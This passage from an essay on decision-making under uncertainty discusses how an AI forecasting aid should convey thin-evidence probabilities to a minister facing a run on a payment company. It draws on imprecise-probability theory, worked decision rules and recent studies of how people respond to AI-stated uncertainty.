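There is some evidence that language models can give good ranges. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), six models forecast the effects reported in economics papers, giving ranges that should have contained 80 percent of them. The ranges contained 75 to 83 percent for five models and 65 percent for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width gave some indication of which questions were hard for the models. These results may not carry over to runs on payment companies, because a model has only two of those to learn from, compared with thousands of economics papers.

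### Keeping a whole set of probabilities

Supporters of imprecise probabilities think a range can be the right state of belief, rather than a sign of indecision. They represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have exact probabilities that fit the evidence. If a coin is known to be fair, every member says the chance of heads is 50 percent, but if nobody knows anything about the coin, their answers range from 0 to 100 percent.

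This approach lets the minister turn down both sides of a bet. Someone with a single probability must find at least one side of every bet acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. That seems a strange requirement for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

A range of probabilities also fits the bets that many people make in experiments. In one, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range for blue does if people dislike betting on unknown odds.

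Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper on how American agencies should treat catastrophes, grants that the dislike of unknown odds may be irrational in a laboratory but defends it elsewhere. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and it may differ from both. The urn might contain green marbles that nobody told us about. This is a good argument for caution in a crisis, where the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

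One objection to imprecise probabilities is that a committee with every possible opinion never learns anything, because however many runs it observes, some members' forecasts will stay near 0 percent and others' near 100. The usual remedy is to leave out the most extreme members. Suppose each member's initial opinion counts for at most two imaginary runs, divided in any way between the two outcomes. After two real runs that needed help, the committee's forecasts range from 50 to 100 percent, and after twenty they range from 91 to 100. But if an initial opinion can count for as many as twenty imaginary runs, the forecasts after two real ones range from 9 to 100 percent. Somebody has to choose this limit, because two runs are too few to determine it, just as they are too few to determine a single prior.

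Ranges can also widen when someone learns something, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an official knows whether the rumor about the payment company is true. He writes the truth about it on the heads side of a fair coin and the opposite on the tails side, then paints over the original markings. He tosses the coin, and it lands showing "the rumor is true". Before the toss, the minister put the chance of heads at exactly 50 percent. Now she knows the coin landed heads only if the rumor is true, and she has no idea whether it is, so her range for heads widens to 0 to 100 percent. The same would have happened if the coin had shown "the rumor is false", so she could have known in advance that looking at it would leave her less sure.

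The philosopher Roger White considers this a serious defect. Defenders reply that each committee member has updated correctly, and that the members now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about the rumor. The defenders seem right about the logic, but the effect would be awkward in practice. If the company's largest customers stop withdrawing, they may have calmed down or already emptied their accounts. If the aid cannot tell which happened, it could correctly widen its range after receiving the news, and a minister who saw that might well suspect a software fault.

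The objection that matters most to her is that a range of probabilities may not settle what to do. Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If a person's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100 percent, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15, so she could refuse each of them. But taking both guarantees her $5. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with ranges could forbid refusing both. Other philosophers found a rule that does, and he accepted the correction, though critics say the rule gives odd advice in other cases. Others think refusing both can be reasonable.

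Many Bayesians reply that a single probability is enough. The minister has to act tonight, and even doing nothing is a bet that a guarantee is unlikely to be needed. They think the weight of evidence is already reflected in how her probability would change if she learned more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the coin she knows to be fair. A Bayesian can answer that she has no good reason to prefer it, since by her own estimate she would win either bet half the time. This answer is hard to fault for a single decision with known costs, but weight matters more when she can postpone the decision.

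### Choosing when the probabilities are weak

Suppose the minister can guarantee balances now, wait, or prepare the conditional guarantee described earlier, which takes effect only if things get worse. The table gives invented costs to the country in millions of dollars. An option's regret in each outcome is how much more it costs than the best option for that outcome.

| Option | Cost if the company needs a guarantee | Cost if it doesn't | Largest regret |
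|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee now | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Prepare a guarantee | 600 | 100 | 200 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |

Choosing by expected value means weighting each cost by its probability and taking the option with the lowest total. If the chance is 75 percent, guaranteeing now costs 375 on average, preparing costs 475 and waiting costs 750. Guaranteeing now is best when the chance is above 50 percent, preparing is best between 20 and 50 percent, and waiting is best below 20 percent.

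With these costs, guaranteeing now is the best choice at every forecast in the earlier table, from 0.60 to 1.00, so the dispute between priors doesn't affect the decision. The dispute over reference classes does, because guaranteeing is best at 75 percent, preparing at 41 percent and waiting at 15 percent. An aid that has the costs should tell the minister which dispute affects the decision, since the range of forecasts alone doesn't show it.

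The thresholds also show which new evidence is worth having. If the staff spent the evening looking for a third run on a payment company, their forecast would still be at least 60 percent. The minister would guarantee balances either way, so the search would not help her tonight. If she could learn for certain whether this company needs a guarantee, her expected cost would fall from $375 million to $300 million. She should be willing to accept a delay that costs less than $75 million to find out.

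Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is guaranteeing now, which costs at most 400, even if the chance of needing a guarantee were one in a thousand. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly when precautions are expensive. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is preparing, with a maximum regret of 200, whatever the odds.

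Acting in stages by preparing a guarantee keeps the minister's options open, but whether it is the best choice depends on how quickly the guarantee can take effect. If her lawyers could put it into effect within an hour, preparing might cost 450 instead of 600 when the company turned out to need help. Preparing would then have the lowest expected cost if the probability of the company needing help were between about 15 and 80 percent, a range that includes the forecasts from all three classes.

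This is a small version of robust decision making, a technique from the research organization RAND. Analysts simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, find the conditions in which it does badly, and redesign it to cope with them. They look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, which suits a thin record better than looking for the best plan under one forecast.

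Critics say worst-case rules can justify anything, and the table shows why. Suppose an opponent of guarantees says that a guarantee might frighten buyers of government bonds and cost the country $2 billion. That is now the worst outcome of both guaranteeing and preparing, so maximin recommends waiting. The opponent didn't have to show that a bond panic was likely, and a supporter of guarantees could reverse the result by imagining a worse disaster from waiting. Restricting the list to plausible disasters would help, but that requires a rough judgment of each disaster's probability.

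Minimax regret can be manipulated in a different way. Suppose somebody proposes a hasty sale to a rival, which would cost 100 if the company needed help and 2,000 if it didn't. The sale's largest regret is 2,000, so a minister following the rule would reject it. But the lowest possible cost when the company needs help is now 100, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 500, while the largest regret of guaranteeing stays at 300. The minister would therefore switch from preparing to guaranteeing because of an option she had rejected.

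Farber sees attractions in a compromise rule that takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results, with more weight on the worst the more pessimistic the official is. The rule needs only simple arithmetic, and an elected official has to choose the weight openly instead of leaving it inside an expert's model. In the table above, though, needing a guarantee is the worse outcome for every option, so a pessimism weight of 0.75 gives the same costs as a 75 percent probability of needing one. The minister would in effect be choosing a probability, and would have no reason under the rule to change it after the next run.

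### How people respond when an AI system states its uncertainty

Stating uncertainty often makes people less confident, but recent experiments offer little evidence that it improves their decisions. People are also strongly drawn to a ready answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong nearly every time.

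In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with access to it. In another, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped a little. When reminded of the stakes before every question, people declined 8 percent of the time with AI and 41 percent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how sure the advice sounded, so they don't know whether people would have been more careful if the AI had expressed doubt.

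Advice with no probability attached can have its largest effect on people who were confident of the opposite. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants could revise their estimates after an AI assistant told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". On average, they moved 7 points toward the advice. They moved furthest when it contradicted an estimate close to 0 or 100 percent, and hardly at all when it agreed with one. The pattern was the same among participants who had learned how accurate the AI was. If ministers respond the same way, "more likely to need a guarantee" would most influence a minister who was nearly certain that no guarantee was needed, even if the aid based its advice on only two runs.

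Adding uncertainty scores doesn't reliably fix this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers. Shading the individual words that the model was unsure of made them agree with the AI more often, and a score for each step of the reasoning made them check other sources less. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from methods that are often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more. But the study suggests that more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

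*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier research with similar results. In one experiment, hedging led people to accept fewer answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The minister might have this problem too, since she has no more runs to learn from than the aid does. However, unlike most participants in these experiments, she can phone the central bank.

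The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to explain why the AI is unsure. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, some participants said they used the stated sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the system less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident when the AI's certainty was low, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

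Officials who are already confident may benefit least. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that when people saw an AI's answer along with its stated confidence, accuracy improved 9 points less for those who began with above-average confidence than for everyone else. Users may also dislike seeing the uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), only 5 of 44 comments about how a prototype displayed uncertainty were positive.

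The most encouraging result comes from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, then practiced with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, many of them close to 0 or 100 percent, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. When the novices later worked without the AI, only the first group was better calibrated, with about a third less calibration error. Its members had learned to give less extreme answers, but they were not clearly better than the other groups at recognizing cancerous cells.

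A ministry could use over-cautious forecasts in this way in training exercises, where officials can work through a hundred invented cases. It should not use them in a real run, because the minister would be basing a decision on a probability that differs from the aid's best estimate.

### Three answers to the minister

The minister asks whether the run will stop without a guarantee. An aid that extrapolates confidently might answer:

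> No. Runs on payment companies stop only when the state steps in, as both previous cases show. Guarantee all balances today, because delay will only raise the cost.

An aid that hedges without content might answer:

> It is difficult to say. Every crisis is different, and many factors could affect the outcome. The ministry should monitor the situation closely and consult experts.

A better answer would be:

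> There is about a 40 percent chance that this company will need a guarantee, though reasonable comparisons give anything from 15 to 75 percent. Only two such companies have had runs, and both received guarantees, so neither shows what happens without one. Those two alone would suggest 75 percent, and a third case could move that to 60 or 80. Of 15 runs on uninsured firms, including these two, six needed help. The first company ran short when customers tried to withdraw a quarter of balances in two days. This one could pay out 70 percent of balances because the central bank has agreed to lend against its bonds, but the bank may refuse if the rumor of losses is true. Checking the bonds would change this forecast most. My judgment, which is not based on a count of past cases, is that the chance would fall to about 10 percent if the bonds are sound and rise to about 90 if they aren't.

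The first answer would be easy to act on and might be right, but it makes a rule out of two cases and omits the central bank's promise to lend. The second answer is true of every crisis, so the minister learns nothing from it about this one.

Her staff can check the third answer by counting the 15 runs and phoning the central bank. They can also work out how likely the answer assumes the bonds are to be unsound. If the forecast is 90 percent with unsound bonds and 10 percent with sound ones, an overall forecast of 40 percent implies a 37.5 percent chance that they are unsound, since 0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the company's auditors think that chance is closer to 5 percent, the forecast should be 14 percent.

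The last paragraph of the answer deals with Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. With the costs in the table, the minister should prepare a guarantee at 40 percent, then wait if the bonds prove sound and guarantee balances if they don't. Checking the bonds would lower her expected cost from $300 million to about $209 million, so the check is worth up to $91 million, minus the cost of delay.

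The 40 percent is the weakest part of the answer because it depends on choosing the middle reference class. The aid would have to defend that choice if the minister asked, and she could reasonably prefer another class. The answer therefore gives the range in the same sentence as the forecast.

A ministry could require this format without retraining a model, although the kind of training Guo and colleagues tested might make the figures more trustworthy. None of the experiments above tested this kind of answer on officials facing a rare crisis. Researchers could do so by giving officials the same forecast in each of the three styles, based on two past runs for some and two hundred for others. If the format works, officials who read the third style should ask for more evidence with only two runs and act sooner with two hundred.
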